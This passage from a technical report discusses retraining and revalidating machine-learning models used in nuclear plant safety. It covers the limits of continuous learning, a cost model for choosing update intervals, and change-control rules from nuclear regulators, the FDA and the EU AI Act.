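CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest dividing an AI system into smaller modules, which makes it easier to isolate a problem. This may reduce retraining, but developers still have to test how an updated module works with the others.

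### Why continuous learning is hard to justify

A continuously learning model would avoid the long wait for a new version, and the theory above shows that learning can keep up with drift that is slow enough. But the theory only gives a bound on average error, while a safety case also has to cover rare and dangerous conditions.

Testing cannot keep up with a model that changes after every reading. If developers run one independent test a day, the model could be very different by the time it has passed the 3,000 tests in the earlier example.

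The model may forget rare events. If each new example reduces the influence of all earlier ones by 1%, a fault record has less than 1% of its original influence after 500 more examples. The model could also learn to treat a sensor's drift as normal before anyone has checked the readings.

Adelard would therefore limit continuous learning to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the model might do in future, such as adjusting a setting within a range where every value is safe. Elsewhere, a copy of the model could learn from new data without controlling anything. Developers would periodically freeze the copy, test it and decide whether to put it into service. This keeps some of the benefits of continuous learning, but each replacement still needs revalidation.

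### How the cost of updates affects the first choice of data

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats retraining as a balance between the cost of an update and the cost of the mistakes that an older model makes. A simple version shows how this affects the choice between focused and broad training data. Suppose each update costs C, and the yearly cost of extra mistakes rises by g for every year since the last one. With T years between updates, the average yearly cost is

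C/T + gT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2C/g).

Suppose g is 4 for a focused model and 1 for a broad one, but the broad model's lower initial accuracy adds a constant cost of 1.5 a year.

| Cost of one update | Best interval, focused | Yearly cost, focused | Best interval, broad | Yearly cost, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 2.0 | 1 year | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 years | 8.0 | 4 years | 5.5 |

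Using the focused model and replacing it often is better when an update costs less than about 1.1. Above that, the broad model is better despite its lower accuracy at launch. A safety limit may require earlier updates than these intervals, which would add to the focused model's cost if it reaches its limit first.

Adelard recommends that, when developers first build the AI, they consider the work needed to maintain the justification. It suggests that AI may be feasible only where the operator expects very few updates or changes to the plant. Developers should therefore estimate the cost and duration of revalidation before they choose the training data.

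### Rules for changing an approved model

Nuclear operators already have procedures for controlling changes to a plant. In the UK, licence condition 22 requires them to control modifications and classify them by their importance to safety. In the US, the NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.59 allows some changes without a licence amendment, but the operator has to evaluate whether they could make accidents or equipment failures more likely or cause new kinds of either. This evaluation is difficult for a retrained model because developers cannot easily predict its new errors.

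In a joint paper, CNSC, ONR and NRC refer to keeping AI updates consistent with a change control and notification process agreed in advance for the application. They also warn that retraining can introduce new biases or overfit the model to the new data. However, they state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it first applies for authorisation. FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

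- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. For example, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as accuracy stays above a set limit for every patient group. The manufacturer still has to test each change, so the plan mainly saves time waiting for approval. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

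The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in service, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the initial assessment.

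Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them according to the provider's instructions. These duties apply even if nobody retrains the model and only its surroundings change.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act, including safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems in service before the relevant date generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly, so an operator who plans to retrain an older model after that date will need to establish whether the update counts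 as such a change.
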